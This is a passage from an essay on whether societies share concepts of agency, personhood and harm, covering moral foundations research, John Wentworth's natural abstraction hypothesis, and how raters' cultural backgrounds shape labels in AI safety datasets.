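Trainee teachers are not typical of Ghanaians, and Atari and colleagues give a similar warning about their own samples. Their participants had enough education to complete an online survey, and the Kenyans and Nigerians answered in English. No participants came from small-scale communities where people live by subsistence and deal mostly with kin, so the 25 populations leave out people like the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans, whose judgements about intention differed most from those of Westerners.

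### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Researchers have also used the foundations to explain why some societies are more permissive than others. Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing, cursing or eating, would be in ten situations, such as a funeral, a library or a bus.

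To measure each society's priorities, the survey included nine dilemmas between an individualizing concern and a binding one, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. The priority given to individualizing concerns was highest in Sweden (1.3 on the resulting scale) and lowest in Ethiopia (−1.9). Participants also gave the main objection that someone who disapproved of each behaviour would have, for instance that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless.

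The main analysis covered 17,288 people in 71 societies. Each extra point on the individualizing scale was associated with ratings 0.28 points more permissive on a six-point scale. As the researchers had predicted, societies high on the individualizing scale were also relatively lenient about vulgar behaviour, which the researchers treat as the everyday form of impurity, and relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. But the effect for vulgarity was tiny, with a standardized coefficient of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for permissiveness overall.

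People in different societies largely agreed about which behaviours were vulgar and which were inconsiderate. When Eriksson and colleagues split the societies into a more and a less individualizing half, the two halves' judgements of vulgarity correlated at 0.96 and their judgements of inconsiderateness at 0.92. Nearly everywhere, people considered kissing in a job interview vulgar and laughing loudly in a library inconsiderate. This suggests that people recognize the same concerns but weigh them differently.

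However, the agreement is partly a product of the method. Participants chose from a short list that did not include disrespect, the objection people in Hong Kong raised most often against harmful acts. Averaging over dozens of societies also hides the exceptions. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that they left out concerns about authority and loyalty.

It is also unclear how much of the explanation depends on moral foundations. A society's score on the dilemmas correlated at 0.90 with its acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce, and at −0.83 with the strength of its religious belief. A simpler summary would be that secular, liberal societies have looser everyday norms. The main results held when the researchers controlled for national income and, separately, for geographic and linguistic closeness. But the researchers used convenience samples in which more than half the participants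 were students, and did not establish full measurement invariance for the dilemmas.

Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with those from a survey of 2000 to 2003 and found that people in the 22 societies compared had become stricter about vulgar behaviour. They had expected it to become more acceptable as purity lost importance. They suggest that vulgarity offends others and that people have become more sensitive to giving offence. This may be right, but it explains the result by harm, as a defender of dyadic morality would.

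### What a purity score shows

A country's high purity score doesn't establish that its people condemn acts that hurt nobody. The questionnaire measures purity with six statements. Four are in favor of chastity, virginity before marriage, natural medicines and treating the body as a temple, and two express discomfort with foul language and with an acquaintance's unusual but harmless sexual fetish. Only the statement about the fetish specifies that no harm is involved. An Egyptian who admires virginity may believe that sex before marriage hurts families, but the questionnaire doesn't ask respondents about this.

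The score also covers only part of what anthropologists mean by purity. Three of the six statements are about sex, and the two on chastity and virginity are much more closely tied to the purity factor than the others. None of the six mentions food or death, so the score would not capture a Bhubaneswar widow's refusal to eat fish. Atari and colleagues tried and dropped other statements, including one that alcohol pollutes the soul.

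A high purity score does not mean that people care less about suffering. Egypt had the highest average for both care and purity, and Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Morocco were also high on both.

Low scores need the same caution. Here are three countries' purity scores beside the average of their other five scores, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Country | Purity | Average of the other five | Difference |
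|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.19 | 4.18 | +0.01 |
| Japan | 2.63 | 2.75 | −0.12 |
| New Zealand | 2.58 | 3.35 | −0.77 |

Japan's raw purity score is close to New Zealand's, but relative to their other concerns, Japanese participants endorsed purity almost as much as Egyptians did. Taking the difference between purity and other scores removes any general tendency to agree or disagree, but people who avoid the ends of the scale will also show smaller differences. The failed invariance test is another reason not to rank countries with similar scores, though Argentina and Chile caused most of the failure. The large gap between Egypt and New Zealand probably reflects a real difference in attitudes to what the statements mention, such as sexual restraint. To learn whether people in the two countries also have different concepts of harm, researchers would have to ask them who they think is hurt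 when purity is violated.

### Rival theories

Atari and colleagues argue that theorists who reduce morality to harm worked in WEIRD societies and offer little support for their view beyond its simplicity. A theory's origin is a reason to test it elsewhere, not evidence against it, and moral foundations theory was also developed largely at American universities. The six factors show that people who endorse one kind of moral statement need not endorse another, but this doesn't settle the dispute. A defender of dyadic morality would expect the same result because people disagree about who is vulnerable, as Womick and colleagues found among liberals and conservatives.

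Morality as cooperation, a theory associated with Curry, is a closer rival to moral foundations theory because it also allows for several kinds of moral concern. In this theory, morality is a set of solutions to the problems of living together. Atari and colleagues list its seven domains as family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property. Returning favours, for example, lets people help each other without being exploited, and respecting property prevents fights over possessions.

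Several of these resemble loyalty, authority and the two forms of fairness, but purity is missing, which Atari and colleagues consider a serious gap. A supporter of Curry's theory could reply that chastity rules help keep families together. A preference for natural medicines is harder to explain as a solution to a problem of cooperation, though it is also doubtful that this preference is a moral one.

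Atari and colleagues call their six foundations the most economical model of the moral domain, but they compared their questionnaire only with its predecessor, so the claim goes beyond their data. Curry's theory is also easier to prove wrong than moral foundations theory, since a society that thought it bad to return favours or help one's family would count directly against it. Moral foundations theorists have always been willing to extend their list, and current candidates include liberty, honour, honesty and ownership. The founders once wrote that there might be 74, 122, 27 or only five foundations, "but certainly more than one".

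## Whether a shared core lies under the variation

People everywhere may draw on the same few moral concerns, as moral foundations theorists assume, without sharing concepts of agency, personhood and harm. Societies may have arrived at the same three concepts because of how the world is, and merely apply them differently. Or each society may have shaped its own concepts to suit its way of life. The argument for each view has a premise that is hard to defend.

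### The natural abstraction argument

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if very different minds would arrive at it because of the structure of the world. An abstraction here is a short summary of something complicated. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) gives the example of balls bouncing around in a box without losing energy. Nobody can predict for long where any one ball will be, because the smallest uncertainty about the balls' positions keeps growing. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box never change. Someone outside the box can predict its effects from those three numbers alone.

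Wentworth's hypothesis has three parts. First, for most physical systems, a much smaller summary contains all the information about the system that is relevant far away. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Third, a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries.

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth uses trees as an everyday example of a natural abstraction. The exact arrangement of a tree's molecules makes no predictable difference to anything far away, so a mind with limited capacity does better to use the concept of a tree. Wentworth considers it fairly obvious that "human" is a natural abstraction too. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Wentworth also placed agency "squarely on the clean side", meaning that it should have a precise mathematical definition, although nobody has found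 one yet.

Wentworth was writing about whether AI systems will learn human concepts. Someone could extend the idea to human societies like this:

1. Different learners in the same world converge on natural abstractions, and are unlikely to converge on other concepts.
2. Societies are different learners in the same world.
3. Societies have converged on concepts of agency, personhood and harm.
4. These concepts are therefore probably natural abstractions.

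The mathematics supports only part of the first premise. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" concerns worlds like ours, in which things directly affect only their neighbours, so only information that survives every step along the way still matters very far off. This limits what a distant learner can use, but doesn't establish which concepts the learner will form. Wentworth told AXRP that the mathematics did not yet address which kinds of agents would converge. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), a review of this research, likewise separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the mathematical description of those abstractions.

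Harm fits the natural abstraction hypothesis less well than agency does. Injury is a useful concept to any observer, since anyone predicting what a hunter will do tomorrow needs to know that his leg is broken. But whether someone wronged him is a question of values. Wentworth originally gave a 70% chance that many kinds of predictive system would develop a simple representation of human values, but later explained that this estimate was for the things people value, such as trees and other people, and is less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions.

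Wentworth said in the interview that some words, especially in politics, are "under social pressure to be bad abstractions". "Person" may well be one of them, because rights, inheritance and compensation can all depend on who counts as a person.

### The social construction argument

The opposing argument starts from that pressure:

1. The boundaries of agency, personhood and harm follow institutions such as kinship and law.
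2. Institutions differ between societies and change over time.
3. When institutions change, the boundaries move with them.
4. The concepts are therefore social products, and nothing in nature fixes where their boundaries lie.

The first premise has good examples, since clans can make a killer's relatives liable and courts can hold a ship liable. Ideas about the mind may also change what counts as harm. According to Luhrmann's entry in The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, people in some societies believe that one person's angry private thought can directly hurt another person's body. People who believe this can reasonably ask whether a sick man's neighbour has been angry with him.

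The third premise is harder to support, because it requires following one society through a change. Research linking strong kinship to inattention to intentions compares different societies, so it can't show what happens when kinship weakens. New Zealand's river law is a change within one society, in which Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person without anything happening to the river. But legislators can create legal persons at will, and doing so needn't change anyone's everyday idea of a person. Parliament was also partly responding to an older Māori idea of the river, so in this case the concept came before the institution.

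### Chasing, fighting and playing

The best evidence of convergence on agency comes from an experiment that hardly depends on words. In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) tested whether people can tell what someone intends just from how they move. In Berlin, pairs of German adults sat in separate rooms and each steered an arrowhead around a shared computer screen. The researchers told them to chase, fight, court, follow, guard or play, and paid them whenever a third person watching the screen guessed the activity correctly. Of the 240 recordings, the researchers kept the 24 that people recognized best.

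They then showed shorter clips of four of these intentions, with dots in place of arrowheads, to 40 other German adults and 23 Shuar adults. The Shuar hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, and these participants had almost no experience of using computers. For each clip, participants chose between two possible intentions, so guessing would be right half the time. Here are the percentages they got right:

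| Intention | German adults | Shuar adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | 73 | 80 |
| Fighting | 83 | 71 |
| Following | 80 | 75 |
| Playing | 83 | 88 |
| All four | 80 | 79 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The groups also made similar mistakes, most often taking something else for play. The similarity is impressive because the experiment favoured the Germans. Other Germans had made the movements, and the researchers had picked the clips Germans found clearest.

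However, the Shuar chose from the researchers' list, so the experiment shows that they could tell chasing from fighting but not that they would have sorted the movements that way unprompted. With 23 participants, it could also have missed a moderate difference. Barrett and colleagues call their conclusion about universality tentative because they tested only two cultures. The result also concerns only one part of agency, since people who agree that one dot is chasing another may still disagree about whether thunder has intentions.

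### Whether small children understand false beliefs

Understanding an agent also involves knowing that it can be wrong. In a typical test, a child watches someone put a toy in a basket and leave, and then someone else moves the toy to a box. A child who understands false beliefs expects the first person to look in the basket. When researchers ask children aloud where that person will look, children begin to answer correctly between the ages of four and seven, depending on the society.

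Barrett, Broesch and colleagues (2013), in *Early false-belief understanding in traditional non-Western societies*, suspected that children understand false beliefs well before they can answer questions about them. They tested young children in rural communities in China, Ecuador and Fiji, using tasks that rely on spontaneous reactions, such as where a child looks. The results resembled those from Western children, and the researchers concluded that this understanding is probably an evolved ability that appears early everywhere. The Fijian children were Yasawans, whose elders give intentions unusually little weight in moral judgement.

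Later work has cast doubt on the reliability of these tasks, which would otherwise provide excellent evidence for a shared core. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test in many laboratories of whether people look ahead differently when an agent knows something and when it does not. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. In pilot studies, toddlers had anticipated where an agent with a goal would go. In a large replication by Kaltefleiter (2022), children did better than chance in one false-belief condition and worse than chance in another.

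Even success on these tasks may not require any idea of belief. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning over time* (2025) describes the simpler explanation that infants follow a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something". An infant following that rule would look at the basket without thinking about anyone's mind.

The evidence that infants have moral preferences has weakened too. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, report that 37 laboratories tried to confirm that infants prefer characters who help others over characters who hinder them, but the results did not support it. McMillan and colleagues can't tell whether the preference doesn't exist or the method failed to detect it. For now, the research on infants provides little evidence about whether concepts of agency or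 harm develop before culture shapes them. Studies that question older children are safer evidence, and they suggest that children in quite different societies come to understand false beliefs, though at different ages.

### Thinking, believing and knowing

Adults in different countries also draw fine distinctions between mental states. English speakers tend to say that someone "thinks" a shop is open but "believes" that God exists. Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021), in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, tested for the same distinction in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, using the nearest local words. In the first study, 344 people completed sentences by choosing one of the two verbs. In all five countries, they chose the counterpart of "believe" more often for religious statements than for factual ones. A second study, in which 388 people filled the gap in their own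 words, found the same pattern.

These results might only mean that people associate the word "believe" with religious subjects, as they do "pray". So the third study kept the final sentence the same and changed the story before it. A woman refuses aspirin, either because her medical school teaches that water is the cure for headaches or because her church teaches that prayer is. Participants then chose whether she "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. They chose "believes" more often in the religious stories in every country except Ghana, where the difference was close to zero. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that many Ghanaians may regard the supernatural as a matter of fact, though a small follow-up with Ghanaian undergraduates did seem to find the distinction.

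However, the five countries are not independent cases. Bislama, the language used in Vanuatu, is an English-based creole, and the two words tested there were *ting* and *bilif*. The participants in Ghana and Vanuatu were also overwhelmingly Christian, and may have learned to talk about belief from the same religious tradition as the Americans. The results from Thailand and China are more useful, because the Thai participants were Buddhist and most of the Chinese had no religion.

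Judgements about knowledge also show a common pattern. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) reports a study of 17 populations, some of them Indigenous, across 11 countries and 14 languages. It examined whether people demand more evidence before saying that someone knows something if a mistake would have serious consequences. The stakes made no detectable difference when the story fixed the evidence, but they did when participants had to say how much evidence the person should collect. Few people would notice this inconsistency, so it is unlikely to have spread between these populations in the way a philosophical theory could.

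### Word meanings found in every language

If some words have exact equivalents in every language, their meanings are good candidates for a shared core. The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard believe they have found 65 such meanings, which they call semantic primes. A semantic prime is a meaning that can't be defined in simpler terms. Wierzbicka started with 14 in 1972, and the list grew as linguists tested it on more languages, until it settled at 65 in 2014.

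*On Folk Conceptions of Mind, Agency and Morality* (Wierzbicka, 2006) builds agency from three primes, SOMEONE, DO and WANT, and morality from GOOD, BAD and DO. For example, people everywhere can think that someone did something because they wanted to, but "mind", "belief" and "intention" have meanings specific to English. The English word "mind" refers mainly to something that thinks and knows, while the nearest Russian, Japanese and Korean words refer to something that also feels, wants and chooses between good and bad. If Wierzbicka is right, psychologists who ask whether everyone has a concept of mind are asking about a concept specific to English.

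Several linguists dispute particular primes. In *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later* (2021), Wierzbicka lists doubts about KNOW, THINK, ALL, ONE and TWO, and about FEEL in Nepali and Igala, a Nigerian language. The doubts about FEEL matter most here, since many accounts of harm depend on a victim who feels something.

Wierzbicka treats the dispute over PART as the most serious. David Nash and David Wilkins argue that Warlpiri, an Australian language, has no word for it. Wierzbicka replies that Warlpiri speakers can say that a body "has" a head, arms, legs and "many other things", and that "things" here means "parts". This shows that Warlpiri speakers can express the idea, but if an ordinary word counts as a prime whenever it expresses the right idea in context, it is hard to imagine a language that would fail the test.

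Even if researchers agreed on a list of concepts that every language has words for, most of the variation would remain. Every language may have a word for SOMEONE, but an Ojibwa speaker could apply it to the sun and an American might not. Likewise, people whose languages both have a word for BAD can still disagree about whether spitting is worse than hitting.

### Societies as independent learners

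The main weakness of the natural abstraction argument is its second premise. Barrett and colleagues chose two very different cultures because students from several countries may have grown up with much the same films and computers, so counting them as separate tests would exaggerate the evidence. But all humans, including Shuar and German adults, have the same kind of brain, which natural selection shaped long before their ancestors separated. If natural selection gave all humans the ability to recognize chasing and fighting, as the researchers suspect, then the agreement between the two groups counts as one result, not two.

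Wentworth could reply that natural selection is itself a kind of learner, and that it arrived at the concept of an agent because animals need to tell a predator from a playmate. That may be true, but convergence requires more than one learner. Natural selection might equally have produced a concept useful only to social animals of about our size.

Artificial learners would provide a better test. Wentworth proposes building simulated worlds whose abstractions researchers know in advance, and checking whether different systems learn them. To test for a concept of agency, researchers could train a system on recordings of moving animals, without human descriptions, and look for a simple internal signal that separates animals from falling leaves. Systems trained on human writing can't settle the question, because they may have learned our concepts from that writing.

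Minds might also find several good summaries of the same thing. In a comment under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, a reader objects that abstractions can be useful without being unique, and points to competing schools in science. The Ngöbe emphasis on interaction and the American students' emphasis on consciousness may both be good ways to predict what an animal will do.

Wentworth similarly accepts that if a house beams a television programme in one direction and its residents' heartbeats in another, observers in the two places will summarize the house differently. But *Alignment By Default* requires a natural abstraction not to depend much on the observer's position. If two societies' concepts of a person differ because their institutions direct attention to different things, those concepts fail this requirement.

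### Different use of the same concept

The social construction argument has a gap between its third premise and its conclusion. Institutions may change how people use a concept, or what they apply it to, without changing the concept itself. Yasawans, for example, gave intentions more weight after an experimenter had them list thoughts. Someone who moves from a clan to a city may begin to excuse accidents without learning more about what an accident is.

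Researchers would need to find differences in how the concepts are structured to show that the concepts themselves are social products, and these differences are the least well established. The Ngöbe interviews and the five-country survey of mental capacities suggest some such differences, but the interviews involved few people, and the survey also found the same division between mind and body in every country.

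The social construction argument is strongest for personhood. It is hard to name a feature that a Tallensi ancestor, a company and a newborn baby share, other than being treated as a person by somebody.

### A shared core with local boundaries

A middle position is that people everywhere share a small core, but societies differ in how far they extend it and how much weight they give it. The core of agency would be someone doing something because they want to. The core of harm might be someone doing something bad to someone else, which is close to what defenders of dyadic morality propose. Kinship, law and religion would then determine whether the sea counts as someone, whether a dead husband can suffer and whether a mistake is an excuse. Wierzbicka's account has this form, with each language combining universal meanings into its own concepts.

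This position fits the evidence on agency best. It explains why Shuar and German adults interpret moving dots alike although other societies disagree about whether plants and thunder are agents. It also fits the five-country survey's suggestion that children have to learn how to classify emotions. The evidence on harm is more mixed, because many Chinese students condemn spitting more consistently than hitting. The core of personhood may be only the idea of someone, with institutions supplying the rest.

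The middle position can be made to fit any finding, because its defenders can attribute every similarity to the core and every difference to the boundary. To test it, they have to say in advance what belongs to the core. If the core of agency is acting because one wants to, then a society whose members could not tell chasing from following, even in scenes they knew well, would be evidence against the position. So would a society whose members understood the scenes but explained them without mentioning what the participants wanted, unless they were only following a norm against discussing other minds.

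The natural abstraction argument would be less plausible if artificial systems learned to predict people and animals well without human descriptions, yet had no internal representation corresponding to an agent. Evidence against the social construction argument would be a community whose kinship system and courts had changed completely, but whose members still drew the boundaries of personhood and harm where their grandparents had. Researchers could look for this by presenting the same stories to several generations of families who have moved from clan-based villages to cities, and to relatives who stayed behind.

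## Who rates the harm in AI safety datasets

AI developers have to decide which outputs a model should avoid, even though researchers haven't settled whether people everywhere share a concept of harm. They usually decide by asking people, and the answers go into safety datasets, which they use to train and test models.

### From an item to a label

A safety dataset consists of items, such as social media comments, chatbot replies, or pictures with the prompts that produced them. The developers write a guideline on what to look for, and several raters judge each item as safe or unsafe, or score it on a scale. The developers then combine the ratings into one label, often by taking the majority or the average. Developers can use these labels to train a filter for harmful content or to test whether a model recognizes harm.

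A harm label depends on choices at every step of the labelling. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that two doctoral researchers in computer science labelled its data. One did not recognize some obscure offensive terms, and the two sometimes disagreed about how severe sexual content was. They labelled ambiguous cases non-harmful, which they considered the conservative choice. Another team could just as reasonably consider it conservative to label them harmful.

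Raters can still use their own ideas of harm when they are given guidelines. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments from people who had rated AI-generated images for bias, sexual content and violence. Some raters found distorted faces disturbing, although the instructions did not mention image quality. Others judged the prompt as well as the image, calling a prompt racist even when the image was harmless.

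A majority vote can also hide a whole group's judgement. Suppose ten people rate a joke about a dead man. Seven come from a place where most people think the dead can't be hurt, and one of them calls the joke harmful. The other three come from a place where people think a dead man's spirit can suffer, and all three call it harmful. Only four of the ten object, so the label is "safe". A filter trained on this label learns to let such jokes through, and the dataset doesn't show that one group objected unanimously. If the developers had recruited five people from each place, and the share objecting in each group had stayed the same, about six of the ten would have objected and the label would have been "harmful".

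### Whether culture predicts ratings

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for safety datasets that record where raters come from as well as details such as age and gender. They followed citations from well-known datasets and searched the papers of major conferences, which produced 1,062 candidate records, of which only eight qualified. Many of the candidates may not have been safety datasets, so these counts don't show what share of safety datasets record raters' backgrounds. In one of the eight, NLPositionality, 97% of raters came from a single cultural zone.

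A cultural zone is a group of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey, as shown on the Inglehart-Welzel map. One axis of the map runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Zones do not always follow geography. For example, the Philippines is in the Latin American zone.

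For each dataset, Saakyan and colleagues fitted a multilevel regression, a model that separates differences between groups from differences between individual people and items:

rating = baseline + zone + ethnicity + age + gender + rater + item + error

The zone, ethnicity, age and gender terms measure the average shift for each group. The rater term measures how much more harshly or mildly one person rates than others with the same background, and the item term measures how bad people generally find that item. Without these two terms, one severe rater who judged hundreds of items could look like a cultural difference. Where raters could only answer yes or no, the same terms predict the log odds of an "unsafe" rating.

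This model fit significantly better than one without a zone term in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were NLPositionality, with its lopsided sample, and DIVE, whose raters all lived in Britain or the United States. In DIVE, the zone of a rater's birthplace predicted ratings by itself (p = 0.003), but not once the model included ethnicity, age and gender (p = 0.58). Two of the six datasets where zone improved the fit, D3 and CulturalFrames, did not record ethnicity, so part of the apparent effect of zone there may be an effect of ethnicity.

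The effect was also small, so cultural zone is a very weak predictor of how strict a rater will be. Across the eight datasets, adding the zone reduced the unexplained variance between raters by an average of 4.6%. The reduction was 18.5% for CulturalFrames and averaged 2.7% for the other seven. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so some may have given harsher ratings because they saw worse images.

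Culture could still matter a great deal for particular items, because the zone term only measures whether people in a zone are harsher overall. If people in one zone object to insults to religion and people in another object equally often to insults to gay people, the two zones will have the same average. The term can also pick up differences unrelated to harm, such as a habit of choosing high numbers.

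### Items that only one group calls unsafe

To find disagreements about particular items, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into the four quadrants of the map. For each item, they estimated the probability, H, that most people in a quadrant would call it unsafe. They counted a quadrant only if at least three of its members had rated the item. The cultural sensitivity score is the probability that one quadrant would call the item unsafe while all the others would call it safe:

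sensitivity = H for one quadrant × (1 − H) for each other quadrant

One comment in D3 was a question about how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant called it harmful, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. The method gives H = 0.002 for the first group and 0.98 for the second. If these were the only two groups, the score would be 0.98 × 0.998, or about 0.98. A majority vote among these 13 raters would label the comment safe.

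Saakyan and colleagues called an item culturally sensitive if its score was above 0.5. On average, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive in the six datasets where several quadrants had rated the same items. The researchers conclude that datasets without culturally varied raters would mislabel roughly this share as safe.

The number of items a dataset would mislabel depends on which raters it leaves out. D3, the largest dataset, would mislabel 289 of its 4,453 items (6.5%) without raters from the traditional, survival quadrant, but only 12 without those from the secular, survival quadrant. If all its raters came from the secular, self-expression quadrant, it would mislabel 359 (8%), plus any items that two or more of the other quadrants would call unsafe, which the score does not count.

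The 10% also depends on the cutoff, falling to 3.4% if the score has to exceed 0.7 and to 0.4% if it has to exceed 0.9. When a quadrant has few raters, chance can easily produce a high score. With three raters in each of two quadrants, an item counts as sensitive if two people in one quadrant object and nobody in the other does. If both groups came from the same population, in which a third of people would object, chance alone would flag the item about 19% of the time. Most items had more raters, so the rate of false alarms should be lower. Researchers could estimate it by randomly shuffling raters between quadrants and counting the sensitive items again.

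Some of the disagreement may also come from how people use rating scales, with some choosing "slightly offensive" where others choose "not offensive". In most datasets with a scale, the researchers counted any rating above the lowest point as "unsafe". By this measure, raters in the traditional, survival quadrant judged about 60% of the D3 items unsafe, compared with about 37% in the secular, survival quadrant. For these reasons, the 10% is better understood as the share of items that deserve a second look than as the share with a wrong label.

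Using countries to represent cultures probably hides some real disagreement because it ignores differences within each country, and grouping countries into quadrants probably hides more. Results can also depend on how raters are assigned to countries. In DIVE, zones based on country of birth predicted ratings but zones based on nationality did not (p = 0.34), while D3 recorded only where people lived. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that their groups are crude and call them a pragmatic starting point.

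### Offensiveness in 21 countries

D3 comes from *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), in which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive they found English-language social media comments, on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and a group of East and Southeast Asian countries that included China (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly.

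The researchers gave half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and rude or vulgar words meant to insult someone. The definition reduced the regional differences only modestly. This suggests that people disagreed about more than the meaning of "offensive", since the definition should otherwise have removed most of the disagreement, although they may also disagree about what counts as "rude" or "vulgar". All the participants were fluent in English, which is unusual in many of these countries.

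Differences between people accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions. This agrees with the small effect of cultural zones, but it is not independent evidence, because D3 is one of the eight datasets in the later analysis.

Participants also completed the newer Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Differences in care and purity statistically explained part of the regional differences in ratings. A person whose care score was one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. Country averages had no statistically clear effect, and Davani and colleagues infer that individual values matter more than national ones. That inference is too strong, because the estimated effect of a country's average care score was larger (0.27), though very uncertain because it was based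 on only 21 countries. Answering habits could also explain some of the link between care scores and ratings, since someone who tends to choose high numbers will appear both more caring and more easily offended.

The study also compared its new ratings with labels that earlier raters had given the same comments. The earlier labels matched the new ratings from sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Western Europe weakly, and those from Oceania and the East Asian group even less, which suggests that safety labels do not simply reflect Western opinion. Davani and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises partly because many paid raters live in poorer countries. When a dataset does not record who its raters were, its users can't tell whose judgements it contains.

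### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The DIVE dataset shows that the wording of a question affects how much groups disagree. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, showed 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts to 637 people. They recruited similar numbers from each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and most images received ratings from 20 to 30 of these groups. Raters said how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. Wang and colleagues, who took their comments from the same study, report these average scores on a scale from 0 to 4:

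| Raters | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Every group thought others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The groups also agreed more about harm to others, where the gap between Black and White raters was 0.19 points, compared with 0.39 for harm to oneself. People who are not hurt by a picture often seem to know that someone else would be, so the groups' ideas of harm may be more alike than their own reactions are. A developer who asks "How harmful do you find this?" will probably record more disagreement than one who asks about other people. Saakyan and colleagues analysed DIVE using the answers about harm to oneself, which may have made the groups look further apart.

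Women gave higher scores than men, and the difference was almost the same after Wang and colleagues removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images. The many images that showed women in sexual or stereotyped ways therefore seem to explain little of the difference.

Safety datasets often have only three to five ratings per item, so Rastogi and colleagues simulated what small panels would decide. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then compared the average scores. In the "bias" category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images (about 6%) that the other panel usually passed. The rate might be lower in an ordinary dataset, because the researchers chose images that had divided earlier raters.

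Those earlier raters had training in safety policy. They and two automated filters unanimously passed 307 of the 450 bias images, and both the trained raters and the filters missed many bias images that the DIVE raters considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether the training or the lack of variety caused these misses.

### Language models in place of raters

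Recruiting people from many countries is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to play them. In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) used this method to look for harm that outsiders would miss. They wrote 10,709 prompts for scenes that seem ordinary but have a harmful meaning in one of six regions. One describes a smiling tourist making a two-finger gesture with the back of the hand outwards, an insult in parts of Europe. Another 2,648 prompts describe scenes recognizably harmful anywhere, such as an armed robbery.

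A single model then rated every prompt seven times, once as an anthropologist from each of the six regions and once with no cultural role. It scored how strongly the scene fitted a named category of harm, from 0 to 10. On the culture-specific prompts, its scores averaged 7.74 when it played an anthropologist from the relevant region and 6.92 when it had no role. On the other prompts, the two sets of scores were almost identical.

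The roles included notes on each region's history and symbols, which seem to explain the higher scores. The East Asian judge averaged 7.67 on East Asian prompts with its own notes, 7.45 with no notes and 7.16 with the European notes. Telling the model to look for hidden meanings is probably not the cause, because the European notes should then have raised scores as well. In about a third of cases, a symbol or theme from the notes also appeared in the prompt or its explanation, but a gap of 0.63 points remained after excluding these cases.

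This is good evidence that a model with the right background knowledge can recognize a documented insult, but much weaker evidence that it judges as people from the region would. Judges playing the other five regions, where the scenes should look innocent, still gave them about 6.9 out of 10 on average. One reason may be that the instructions told every judge which kind of harm to look for. Jang and colleagues also kept only prompts that a native speaker had confirmed as harmful, so the benchmark can't show how often a simulated judge would object to a scene that local people consider harmless. The confirmations came from 26 people, including one Brazilian and one Argentinian for all of South America.

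Saakyan and colleagues tested models against people's ratings, with less encouraging results. They trained two models on the quadrants' judgements and instructed two others to imitate raters from each quadrant. The models did better than a rule of calling everything unsafe in two of the three datasets, but not consistently in D3, the only one with all four quadrants. Rastogi and colleagues told a model to answer as, for example, an Asian woman of a particular generation. This raised the correlation with real ratings from 0.02 to 0.23, still low.

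These results are compatible with those from *CuRSE-Bench*, because a model can learn a gesture's meaning from a reference book, but to predict whether five people in Ghana will mind a joke about a church, it has to know how much they care. These models were all small, so larger ones may do better. Language is another obstacle. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) compared how well five automated moderation systems and native speakers of 11 languages could tell implicit hate speech from harmless text. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system did reliably worse than the people, by between 6 and 55 percentage points.

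### Collecting better ratings

Saakyan and colleagues recommend stratified recruitment, with quotas by cultural quadrant as well as by age, gender and ethnicity, so that each group has enough raters. Splitting each of the 30 groups in DIVE by the four quadrants would make 120 groups. With 24 raters per group, each paid $22.50 as in DIVE, wages would total about $65,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

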